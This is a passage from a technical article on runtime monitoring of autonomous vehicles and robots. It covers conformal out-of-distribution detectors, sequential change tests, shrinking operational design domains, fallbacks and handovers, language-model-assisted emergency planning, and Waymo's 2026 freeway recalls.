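Here n is the number of calibration images. If 9 of the 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The detector raises an alarm when p is at or below a chosen level α. For a normal image, the chance of an alarm is then at most α, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026).

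The proof assumes that the new image and the 999 calibration images are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to thousandth, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. This holds for softmax, Mahalanobis distance or any other score, as long as the scoring rule stays fixed after training.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that scored every image at random would satisfy it, but would flag flooded streets at the same 1% rate as normal ones. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the data change drastically but the p-values stay evenly spread between 0 and 1, so no test based on them can detect the change. This happens even though the score uses full knowledge of the data before the change.

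Engineers can guarantee detection only if they have labelled examples of what the system must recognise. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calibrates its thresholds on such examples. A guarantee based on images of fog would cover similar fog, but not floods.

The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this may not reassure a company that has only one set and uses it for every future input. If that set contains few high scores, the robot's false-alarm rate will be too high on every trip. With 999 independent calibration images and a nominal rate of 1%, the actual rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine sets out of ten. The paper offers corrected p-values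 that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but the correction makes the detector miss more outliers.

### An hour of frames

At ten frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1% means 360 flagged frames an hour when nothing unusual is happening. Many will come in bursts, because a scene that triggers one alarm often triggers the next, but even if they all came in bursts of ten, they would interrupt the robot every 100 seconds on average.

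A stricter level α reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. It also requires more data, since the smallest possible p-value with n calibration images is 1/(n + 1). Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires an α of 1/36,000, and so at least 35,999 calibration images. Limiting them to one in 1,000 hours requires nearly 36 million.

Engineers can do better by combining frames, because fog or nightfall lasts much longer than a tenth of a second. Fisher's method merges k p-values into one. If t is their product and x = −ln t, the combined value is:

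t × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + xᵏ⁻¹/(k−1)!)

Five p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.00001 and a combined p-value of 0.011. At a 5% level, the five frames together raise an alarm, although none of them would alone.

The formula assumes independent p-values, but p-values that share a calibration set are slightly dependent, because an unlucky set lowers them all. The effect is negligible for ten frames and 999 calibration images. But Bates and colleagues calculate that when there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, and both numbers are large, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%.

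### Evidence that accumulates

Fisher's method needs a window of fixed length. A conformal martingale instead updates its evidence with every frame, much like the account of a gambler who bets that the inputs are no longer normal. The account starts at 1, and each frame multiplies it by

ε × p^(ε − 1)

where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.5, the factor is 5 for a p-value of 0.01, 1 for a p-value of 0.25, and 0.5 for a p-value of 1. For normal inputs the factor averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the account ever reaches a level λ to 1/λ. With an alarm at 100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the run. Three frames with a p-value of 0.01 multiply the account by 125, which is enough to trigger the alarm from the starting value.

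However, the account has usually fallen far below 1 by the time abnormal frames arrive. A few large wins keep the average factor at 1, but most bets lose, and the account's logarithm falls by an average of 0.19 per normal frame. After one normal minute at ten frames a second, it typically takes 72 frames with a p-value of 0.01 just to bring the account back to 1. After a normal hour, it takes 4,320 such frames, or more than seven minutes.

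Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They start a new account at every frame and combine all the accounts, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that time. In one simulation, this made detection up to about 350 times faster.

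A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is an older way to prevent the account from running down. Before each bet, it tops the account up to 1 if it has fallen below:

Cₜ = max(1, Cₜ₋₁) × factor for frame t

The alarm sounds when C reaches a level R. Because of the top-ups, a false alarm will eventually happen, but the average time before the first one is at least R frames. At ten frames a second, an R of 36,000 makes that average at least an hour. Seven frames with a p-value of 0.01 are then enough for an alarm, since 5⁷ is 78,125. Raising the average to 1,000 hours would add only four frames, or 0.4 seconds, to the delay.

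An average of one hour doesn't rule out a false alarm in the first minute. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's version of the test also keeps the chance of a false alarm within the first m frames at or below m/R, which is 1.7% for the first minute in this example. All these figures assume that normal frames are exchangeable, but frames from a moving camera aren't exchangeable.

### Two tests in simulated driving

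In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) tested martingales on an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stationary car about 100 metres ahead, while a neural network estimated the distance from 20 camera images a second. The simulator renders rain on a scale from 0 to 100. The training images covered 0 to 20, and anything above 20 counted as OOD. In one OOD run, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the cars collided.

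One detector made several reconstructions of each frame, turned the errors into p-values, and kept a cumulative sum of the logarithms of the resulting martingales. A second detector gave each frame a single p-value and calculated a martingale over the last 5 to 20 frames. Both detectors caught all 92 OOD runs. The table shows some results for the second detector.

| Frames in window | Alarm threshold (logarithm) | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay |
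|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 15.1 frames (0.76 s) |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 20.9 frames (1.04 s) |
| 20 | 16 | 1 | 12.0 frames (0.60 s) |
| 20 | 17 | 0 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) |

For a given window, a higher threshold removed a false alarm and lengthened the delay. The longer window was faster and more reliable, apparently because it averaged out more noise.

The delay is the detection time in the margin calculation. At 95 km/h, the car travels 16 metres in 0.6 seconds. The rain setting rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 units per frame, so after 12 frames it was between 1 and 6 units past the limit. A buffer zone for this car would have to extend at least that far, plus an allowance for braking.

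The false-alarm figures are weaker evidence. The normal run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted 7 seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 normal runs total about 13 minutes of driving, and even if none of them produced a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 14 an hour. They also chose the thresholds by a search, apparently on the same runs, which would make the results look better than they would on new runs.

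Some failures cannot be detected from a single frame. A frozen camera, for example, keeps sending an ordinary picture. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores clips of 16 frames. It trains a network to recognise whether a clip is reversed, shuffled, played at double speed, reversed only in its second half, or unchanged, and uses the network's error on this task as the score. The network cannot do this for a frozen clip, which looks the same forwards, backwards and shuffled.

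The detector repeats the task 20 times on each clip with randomly chosen transformations, then combines the 20 p-values by Fisher's method. To keep the calibration clips independent, Kaur and colleagues take only one clip from each of 13 calibration drives at a time. No single p-value can then be lower than 1/14, or about 7%, so the detector must combine them to apply a stricter threshold. Their proof treats the 20 p-values as independent, which is doubtful because all 20 come from the same clip, and a slightly odd but normal clip may lower them all.

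In simulated drives where the weather gradually worsened, the detector needed an average of 0.15 extra clips to detect rain, none for fog or snow, and 1.41 for darkness. An earlier detector based on movement between frames needed about 5 clips for rain and fog and 85 for darkness. But these delays apply at a threshold that also flags 5% of normal clips, which would be 1,800 normal clips an hour at ten overlapping clips a second.

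Kaur and colleagues prove their false-alarm bound for a single clip. For a sequence, the proof would need a fresh calibration set for every clip, which is impractical on the road. In a separate test, the average false-alarm rate matched the chosen level, but they tested no level below 5%.

### Why consecutive frames are a problem

The frames of a video are not exchangeable, because each frame closely resembles the one before and shuffling them would break that pattern. A normal but slightly odd scene therefore produces a series of low p-values.

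In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's normal runs, a speed-limit sign briefly raised the score. Suppose such a sign is in view for one second, at 20 frames a second, and every frame gets a p-value of 0.04. Each frame multiplies the account by 2.5, so after 20 frames it has grown by a factor of 91 million. The calculation treats 20 views of one sign as independent evidence. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive frames are not independent, which is why their second detector uses a short sliding window.

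Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured how overlapping data affects false alarms in forecasting, where a model repeatedly predicts the next 96 values of a series. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. In an artificial test with no change to detect, a martingale with a nominal false-alarm chance of 5% raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh data, and in 58 or 59 when the forecasts overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in this test. A driving monitor that used every 16-frame clip could have the same problem, because consecutive clips share 15 frames.

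Spacing the frames apart delays detection. Suppose scenes on the robot's route become unrelated after five seconds, so the robot uses one frame every five seconds. A cumulative-sum test that averages at least an hour before a false alarm then needs an R of only 720, and five frames with a p-value of 0.01 are enough. But those five frames take up to 25 seconds to arrive, compared with 0.7 seconds in the earlier calculation, where much of the test's apparent speed came from counting the same evidence repeatedly.

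Robotics researchers often avoid the problem by calibrating on whole runs. They record the highest score in each normal run and set the threshold from those maxima. With 99 normal runs and a threshold at the fifth-highest maximum, at most 5% of new normal runs should contain a false alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a guarantee of this type. The guarantee holds however similar the frames within a run are, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. New runs must not be longer than the calibration runs, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high score.

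With this method, guaranteeing a limit of one false alarm in 1,000 trips takes data from at least 999 normal trips, and the guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which smooths the scores over 50 samples before taking the maximum, lists hardware wear and sensor drift among the possible causes of such a change. Published tests tend to use lenient limits. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports results averaged over false-alarm levels of 15%, 20% and 25% per run. Those levels may be acceptable for a robot arm in a laboratory, but a delivery robot would break off about one normal trip in five.

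Another approach does without exchangeability and corrects itself from its recent errors. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use it to predict whether a car will hit an obstacle. Their monitor puts an interval around each prediction and updates its working error level a after each outcome:

new a = a + g × (target − e)

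Here e is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and g sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5% and g at 0.01, each error lowers a by 0.0095, which widens the next interval, and each success raises a by 0.0005. The long-run error rate approaches 5% for any sequence of inputs.

But the method can do well on average and still do badly in the first minute of fog. It also needs prompt feedback on whether each prediction was right. Lin and colleagues' monitor gets this from the car's later position, but an OOD detector gets none, because nobody labels the robot's images as familiar or unfamiliar while it drives.

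Engineers can reweight the calibration scores if only the mix of familiar conditions has changed. Suppose 10% of the calibration images show night, but half of the robot's work in December is in the dark. Each night image should then get a weight of 5, and each day image a weight of about 0.56. *WATCH* (2025) builds martingales from such weighted p-values. As Hennhöfer and colleagues note, reweighting can't help with conditions that are missing from the calibration set, because it has no scores for them.

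Lasting changes are harder to detect when a system keeps learning while it operates. In Han and colleagues' tests, the learning model adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors looked normal again, while the errors of the frozen original stayed high. A monitor meant to detect lasting changes should therefore track the errors of a frozen copy.

### Two thresholds

With a single threshold, the system has to treat a slightly odd image as either normal or a reason to stop. Two thresholds divide the scores into three zones: accept, buffer and reject. In the reconstruction test by Sämann and Gross, where familiar images tend to score higher, the scores of normal and OOD images overlapped between 18 and 20 decibels. An engineer could accept images above 20 decibels, reject those below 18, and treat the range between as a buffer, in which the car drives more cautiously while it collects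 more frames. The car would then not have to average 50 frames before every decision.

This buffer is a range of scores, unlike the buffer zone around the ODD, which is a range of conditions. A normal image taken at dawn, well inside the ODD, can score 19 decibels, and so can a foggy image taken outside it.

Streams can also have two thresholds. If frames were independent, a cumulative-sum test running at ten frames a second could issue a warning at R = 6,000 and a full alarm at R = 36 million. False warnings would then come at least ten minutes apart on average, and false alarms at least 1,000 hours apart. After a change that gave every frame a p-value of 0.01, the warning would come after 0.6 seconds and the alarm after 1.1 seconds. More frequent false warnings are acceptable because the response to a warning is milder.

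The monitor in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) has a middle verdict, so it can label a moment "uncertain" instead of "safe". It puts a conformal band around its prediction, and a guarantee for a whole episode requires a wider band than a weaker guarantee does. With a wider band, the monitor presumably marks more moments as uncertain.

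### Thresholds that change with conditions

A single alarm threshold for all weather can meet its target miss rate on average but exceed it in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows this for an object detector, which draws boxes around possible objects and keeps those above a confidence threshold. The target was to miss no more than 20% of objects. With a single threshold, the detector missed 25.1% in fog, while separate thresholds for each type of weather kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%.

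The extra detections came with 1.6 to 6.2 false ones per image. On a second dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image, which would make the output nearly useless for driving. The car also has to identify the weather, and the study's camera-based estimators could not reliably detect fog.

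Separate calibration can prevent an OOD detector from raising an alarm for a condition that should trigger one. If engineers calibrate the detector on foggy images, it no longer flags fog as unusual. This is correct if the ODD includes fog. Otherwise, the detector should treat fog as unfamiliar, or an ODD monitor should catch it.

Engineers can also deliberately raise the false-alarm rate α where a miss would do more harm. The survey *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes monitors that tighten braking thresholds or widen the keep-out zone around a car near schools or on black ice. An OOD alarm could work the same way. If the delivery robot spends two minutes of every hour near schools and raises α there from 1% to 5%, it flags 408 normal frames an hour instead of 360. If it used 5% everywhere, it would flag 1,800.

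Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a score that could drive such adjustments. They trace a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, back to conditions such as fog, poor light or high speed, and turn these links into a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that depend on one another. While the car drives, the network combines the current weather, road type and speed with evidence about the training data, the model's uncertainty and its tests to calculate how much to trust the object detector.

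The score was demonstrated in a CARLA simulation of automated valet parking, but with no alarm threshold and no reported false-alarm or detection rates. Experts supply the initial probabilities, so a confidence of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the detector is right 90% of the time. Engineers could still use the score to raise an OOD detector's α when confidence is low, which would catch more unfamiliar inputs but also cause more false alarms.

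Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also learn ODD limits from simulation records, and their example shows why people need to review the results. For one combination of light and fog, the learned rules exclude speeds just above 44 km/h but allow speeds above 57 km/h in light rain.

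## What the system does once it is in the buffer zone

When an ODD monitor signals that a machine has crossed the declared boundary, or an OOD detector raises an alarm, the machine is usually still moving and controlling itself. It can return to the domain, continue with reduced operation, hand control to a person, or bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The right choice depends on why the machine is outside the domain and which of its parts still work.

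### Four states

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish four states, based on whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its ODD.

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | State 1: normal service | State 2: higher risk |
| Not operating autonomously | State 3: for example, a person drives in permitted weather | State 4: for example, a person drives in a snowstorm |

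A buffer zone is meant for the transition from state 1 to state 2. Hawkins and colleagues expect a system to spend little time in state 2, but they list six ways it can get stuck there. Four involve the boundary: conditions change without warning, as when a car meets a flash flood; the system fails to recognise the boundary; the boundary is vague or has moved; or the system recognises it too late. In the other two, the system recognises the boundary but has to keep driving, because it cannot hand over control or because leaving autonomous mode takes too long, sometimes minutes. If nobody can take over, continuing may be the safest option.

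A car that makes its own emergency stop is also in state 2 until it comes to rest, because software is still steering and braking. The buffer zone therefore has to be wide enough for the car to finish stopping inside it.

If a person takes over, the system moves to state 3 or 4. Hawkins and colleagues consider a handover from state 1 safe if it succeeds within an appropriate time. They say only that a handover from state 2 should be safe and that it ends a period of high risk. The time limit surely matters even more in state 2, because the system is already driving in conditions it was not approved for while it waits.

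The system should never move from state 3 or state 4 to state 2, because it would then start to drive itself while outside its domain. If a driver in a snowstorm presses the button for a feature limited to clear weather, the feature should not turn on.

Developers also have to work out in advance what the machine may encounter outside its operational design domain. A drone's usual fallback may be to land, but a storm can blow it out to sea, where landing is unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to describe the main features of the outside environment and look for hazards there, and they accept that this covers only what people can imagine. The machine must also be able to perceive that environment well enough with its existing sensors to cope with it.

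### Returning to the domain

Returning to the operational design domain is often the safest response, provided that the system controls whatever has gone out of range. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, an autonomous submersible that sinks below its permitted depth can rise again. Similarly, a vehicle limited to 25 mph but travelling at 35 can brake, and a ship that needs wide channels may be able to choose a different route. A car in a storm cannot change the weather, so it needs some other way to reduce the risk.

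The fault that made a system leave its operational design domain may also stop it from returning. A submersible that sank because its ballast pump failed cannot use that pump to rise. Returning can also be dangerous, for example if a ship is passing overhead. If a system actively tries to return, Hawkins and colleagues therefore want developers to verify the return as well.

A car could try to drive out of the storm, but it would be outside its operational design domain the whole way, and the storm might be moving in the same direction. The delivery robot can do better by waiting under a shelter until the rain eases and conditions are back within its domain.

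### Reduced operation

If the machine cannot return, it may be able to continue more cautiously, as the delivery robot does when it drives very slowly in 5 millimetres of rain an hour. This works only if its software still gives sensible results slightly outside the ODD. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022), which describes the software for a driverless race car, warns that many algorithms fail completely when conditions violate the ODD's assumptions even slightly.

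The paper's main example is the hard constraint, a rule that a motion planner may never break. Suppose a planner must keep at least 10 metres behind the car in front, and another car cuts in 8 metres ahead. No possible movement satisfies the rule at that instant, so the planner may return no plan. With a soft constraint, the planner may break the rule but incurs a penalty for every metre of shortfall, so it will normally choose a plan that restores the gap. If the penalty is too small, the planner may keep a permanent gap of 9 metres to arrive sooner.

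A change in the weather can also make a safe position unsafe before the machine does anything. Fraunhofer researchers studied this with a car that follows another on a motorway. German learner drivers are taught to keep a distance in metres of half their speed in km/h, or 45 metres at 90 km/h. People leave more room when it rains, but an automated car follows whatever safety model its developers gave it. A typical model requires a gap of at least:

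v × t + v² / (2b) − u² / (2c)

Here v is the car's own speed, t its response time and b the braking it can rely on, while u and c are the speed and hardest braking of the car in front. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the response time is half a second. On snow, with invented braking figures of 2 m/s² for the rear car and 3 m/s² for the front one, the required gap is 65 metres. A car following at 45 metres when it reaches the snow is therefore 20 metres too close.

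Fraunhofer's researchers check whether the car could still avoid a collision if the one in front braked hard, and how long it would need to become safe again. In this example, the car would have to brake at 2.3 m/s², which is not possible on the snow. But slowing to 23 m/s reduces the required gap to 40 metres, and the car can reach that speed in two seconds by braking gently at 1 m/s². The researchers set thresholds for the required braking and the recovery time, which determine whether the car continues or performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. Stopping would not remove the danger entirely, because the cars behind are on the same snow.

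### Domains that shrink when something breaks

A fault can leave the car unable to cope with road and weather conditions that it could handle before. Mut, Sauter and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, propose that the car then work out a smaller ODD while driving. For weakened brakes, they suggest lowering the top speed or increasing the minimum distance to other road users. If no suitable ODD exists, the car may have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

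In their worked example, Mut and colleagues measure driving situations by the braking force they require. The ODD includes situations that need up to 2 kilonewtons (kN), and the intact car can supply 3 kN. If a fault reduces this to 2.3 kN, the car can still handle the entire ODD, which they call resilience. If the fault reduces it to 1.5 kN, the adapted domain covers only situations that need up to 0.98 kN. They do not derive this limit, but it is about two thirds of the available force, the same proportion as in the intact car. The car with 2.3 kN has a smaller reserve, since situations in the ODD can require up to 87% of its remaining force.

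Mut and colleagues then lower the top speed in proportion to the lost braking force, so if the brakes lose half their force, they halve the top speed. This is more cautious than keeping the braking distance unchanged, which would take only a 29% cut because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Halving the speed also halves the braking distance.

Mut and colleagues used Nocturne, a driving simulator, to recreate a recorded traffic scene. They capped the speed of a car with weak brakes at 5 m/s in one run and 2 m/s in another. Neither run ended in a collision, but in one of them the car failed to reach its goal, so reduced operation can be safe and still fail to complete the trip. They report no run with weak brakes and no cap, so the demonstration cannot show that the cap prevented a crash.

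Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, applies a similar idea to any part of an automated vehicle. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the architecture that Colwell and co-authors published. In this architecture, health monitors check the vehicle's components and report to a "ROD Manager", which works out the restricted operational domain (ROD), the part of the ODD that the vehicle can still handle. A "ROD Monitor" checks whether the vehicle is inside this smaller domain, and a supervisor selects the driving mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

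*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes an example from Colwell and co-authors in which a sensor failure shortens the vehicle's detection range. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a car needs one second to respond, brakes at 5 m/s², and must be able to stop within the distance it can see. With a range of 100 metres, it can drive at up to 27 m/s (97 km/h). If a fault cuts the range to 40 metres, the limit falls to 15.6 m/s (56 km/h). The ROD Manager would keep city streets in the domain and remove motorways.

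If the car is on a motorway, the sensor's failure puts it outside its domain even though its surroundings have not changed. In the four-state model, the car has moved from state 1 to state 2 because the domain boundary moved. A rain gauge or a map could not detect this exit, so the health monitors have to detect it.

Colwell implemented the approach on the university's research vehicle and presents it as a proof of concept. Nolte and colleagues note that Colwell and co-authors left open how to use the results in the software that plans the driving. Nolte and colleagues want a vehicle to adapt its ordinary decisions to its remaining abilities, for example by avoiding a lane change when a side sensor is weak. They also think the vehicle may need a separate fallback layer, since such decisions can take seconds and some errors need a much faster response. They mention a proposal by Koopman and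 colleagues that vehicles occasionally perform short test manoeuvres to check what they can still do.

Koopman and colleagues also proposed dividing the ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with its own driving style, so that a car drives more slowly and carefully in some of them. This division is based on outside conditions, whereas Colwell's restriction depends on the state of the vehicle. A car could need both, since worn brakes and a wet road can each be acceptable alone but dangerous together.

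### Handing over to a person

A handover gives control to someone who may understand the unfamiliar situation better, but it is slow. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver can need around 35 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. This takes much longer than grasping the wheel because the driver must also work out where the car is, what the traffic is doing and why the system is handing over control.

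At 100 km/h, a car travels almost a kilometre during a 35-second handover. The system has to stay safe over that distance, so the margin must cover those 35 seconds of action time. If rain can intensify by 2 millimetres an hour each minute, as in the delivery robot's example, the handover alone adds about 1.2 millimetres an hour to the margin. No realistic margin is wide enough for a sudden flood, so the car needs a response of its own.

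Long periods of reliable operation make it harder for a human to take over. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, and often fail to step in when they should. They also lose practice, and then have to take over in unusual conditions that require more skill than ordinary driving. Remote operators also have difficulty getting all the necessary information in time.

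People can also intervene when they should not. If the car slows down for a hazard the driver has not noticed, the driver may think the system is faulty and accelerate. The driver may also be mistaken about who is in control. If they believe the car is still steering after it has released the wheel, nobody is steering. A good handover therefore needs a clear moment when control transfers, and a fallback in case the person does not respond.

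### Reaching a minimal risk condition

A car that only has to stop needs fewer working parts than one that has to finish its trip. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), designers should therefore decide, for each fault, whether the car must keep driving in a reduced mode or need only reach a minimal risk condition. The paper also cites evidence that the timing of the manoeuvre and how the car stops affect safety after a fault.

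A fixed rule such as "stop immediately" can be wrong, because the safer choice depends on how risky it is to keep driving. In an invented example, a car has a damaged sensor on a road without a hard shoulder, and recovery will take 20 minutes. Standing in the lane carries 1 unit of risk a minute, or 20 in total. The car could instead drive for two minutes to a lay-by at 4 units a minute and wait there at 0.1, for a total of 10, so driving on is better. But if the damage raises the risk of driving to 10 units a minute, the total becomes 22 and the car should stop at once.

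Some machines cannot stop safely, so they fall back on a set of behaviours instead. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can enter a "safe mode", in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands. Hawkins and colleagues suggest developing similar behaviours for other autonomous systems, such as underwater vehicles. A road vehicle is a harder case than a satellite because it has to protect its passengers and everyone around it.

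Passengers and other road users may not face the same risk. A sudden stop may protect a pedestrian but endanger the passengers if a lorry is close behind. Hawkins and colleagues observe that engineers decide which risks are acceptable, while passengers and other road users bear them. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to document and communicate the basis for the decision.

### An alarm that triggers a new plan

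Most of the fallbacks described so far follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. An unfamiliar input may require the system to choose between fallbacks, which can take several seconds. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that keeps the fallbacks available while it chooses.

AESOP first runs a fast nearest-neighbour detector, which raises an alarm if no stored description from normal operation resembles the current scene. A slower step then uses a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to assess whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to use. For example, a previously unseen keyboard on the ground should trigger the alarm but need not prevent a drone from landing nearby.

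Meanwhile, a planner ensures that the system can still carry out its fallbacks. In the simulation, it planned four seconds ahead in 0.1-second steps. Besides its route to the landing site, the drone always had paths to two emergency sites, a car park and a field. These emergency paths were identical for the first 1.5 seconds, the maximum time allowed for the language model to respond, and then separated. After an alarm, the drone followed the shared section, which usually meant slowing down and descending. When the model's answer arrived, the drone could still take either emergency path or resume its delivery.

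Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two simpler planners in 500 simulated scenarios. AESOP reached the chosen site in 100% of cases. A planner that looked for an escape only after detecting a danger reached it in 15%, and one that always kept a fallback plan but did not account for the language model's delay reached it in 23%.

The comparison is strong evidence that a planner should allow for the time the language model takes to respond. But it measures only whether the drone reached the site the model chose, and that choice may be wrong. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, the best model, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, failed to call for a fallback in 11% of dangerous anomalies and called for one in 10% of harmless anomalies.

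AESOP's mathematical guarantee also depends on the time limit. On the real drone, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through an anomaly, and GPT-4 took 18.9. A drone can slow down and wait, but a car at 25 m/s would travel 78 metres in 3.1 seconds. The limit has to cover the slowest answer, and Sinha and colleagues left open what the system should do if the answer comes too late. Newer models may be faster, but the network can still cause delays.

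In hardware tests, the drone diverted to a second landing box when another drone occupied its first. When both were occupied, it moved to a holding area and hovered. It also landed normally after the keyboard triggered a harmless alarm. These tests show that the parts work together on a real aircraft, but they are too few to establish a failure rate.

A later system, FORTRESS, does most of its slow computation before anything goes wrong (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). During normal flight, a vision-language model searches the camera image for possible refuges, such as empty flat roofs. Another model lists general dangers, such as high temperature or people nearby. On the drone, finding refuges took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model, but the results were already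 stored when an alarm came. Checking a location for danger then took about 0.01 seconds, and planning a path took 1.3 seconds.

The system recognises a danger by comparing a description of each location with the listed dangers and with descriptions of safe scenes. It can treat a ladder as harmless and a person on a ladder as a hazard, even if it has never seen such an accident. In tests with a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version recognised 82% of dangerous descriptions and 98% of safe ones. In simulated drone flights, Ganai and colleagues found that FORTRESS produced safe plans more often than a planner based on AESOP. The AESOP-based planner did not avoid such hazards on its way to a refuge.

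Preparing refuges in advance introduces a new weakness, because a refuge can change after the system stores it. A roof that was empty ten seconds ago may now have people on it. The final danger check may catch this, but it draws a fixed circle around each hazard and does not predict movement. FORTRESS also handles only stationary refuges, so it could not guide a car into a gap in moving traffic.

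### Waymo's closed freeways

The robotaxi company Waymo had to withdraw part of its service twice in 2026 because its cars kept driving into closed sections of freeway. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after its robotaxis had entered highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). Some had driven past ramp closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo updated the software and paused its freeway service (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026).

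The entries continued in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The update had not solved the problem, but we cannot tell whether it had improved the software without knowing the number of freeway miles driven before and after it.

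On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

Two recalls followed, both reported on 30 November and each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned the closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had fixed one problem with software before it filed the recall, and was still working on the other. To deal with the closed lanes, Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways. This resembles Colwell's restricted domain, but people imposed the restriction on a whole fleet after a series of incidents, while Colwell's vehicle would restrict itself within moments of a fault.

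*Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) describes a software issue that could send cars into closed construction zones at speed. The description does not establish whether the entries counted as exits from Waymo's ODD or as failures inside it. If the ODD excluded closed work zones, the cars crossed the boundary into state 2 and kept driving, so the system failed either to recognise the boundary or to respond to it. If the ODD included them, the cars never left state 1. An ODD monitor would have had no exit to report, and the driving software itself should have obeyed the closure.

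## What caution costs

Waymo suspended all its freeway trips in November 2026 to avoid mistakes at a small number of closed lanes. Inner margins, alarms and fallbacks also give up useful service to avoid mistakes. Some of these losses fall on customers and others on people who never chose to use the machine.

### Lost service

Some of the best figures on how much service is lost to weather limits come from drones. *Weather constraints on global drone flyability* (Gao, Hugenholtz and colleagues, 2021) compares ten years of hourly weather data from around the world with manufacturers' stated limits. A common commercial drone should fly only between 0 and 40 °C, in winds of up to 10 m/s and without rain. At the median location, these limits leave 5.7 hours of flying a day, or 2.0 hours if flights are limited to daylight. A weather-resistant delivery drone, rated for temperatures down to −20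 °C, winds of up to 14 m/s and up to 50 millimetres of rain an hour, can fly for 20.4 hours a day. The common drone could fly 95% of the time in Alexandria but only 30% in Singapore.

Small changes to a drone's weather limits can greatly change how often it can fly. For the world's 100 most populous cities, Gao and colleagues calculate that raising the common drone's limits from 10 m/s of wind and no rain to 15 m/s and 1 millimetre of rain an hour would increase its flyable time from 41% to 87%. Elsewhere they put the starting figure at 64%, so the gain may be smaller. If a drone can handle the higher limits but its operator keeps an inner margin by applying the lower ones, it loses between about a quarter and a half of its flyable time.

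### Stops that create danger

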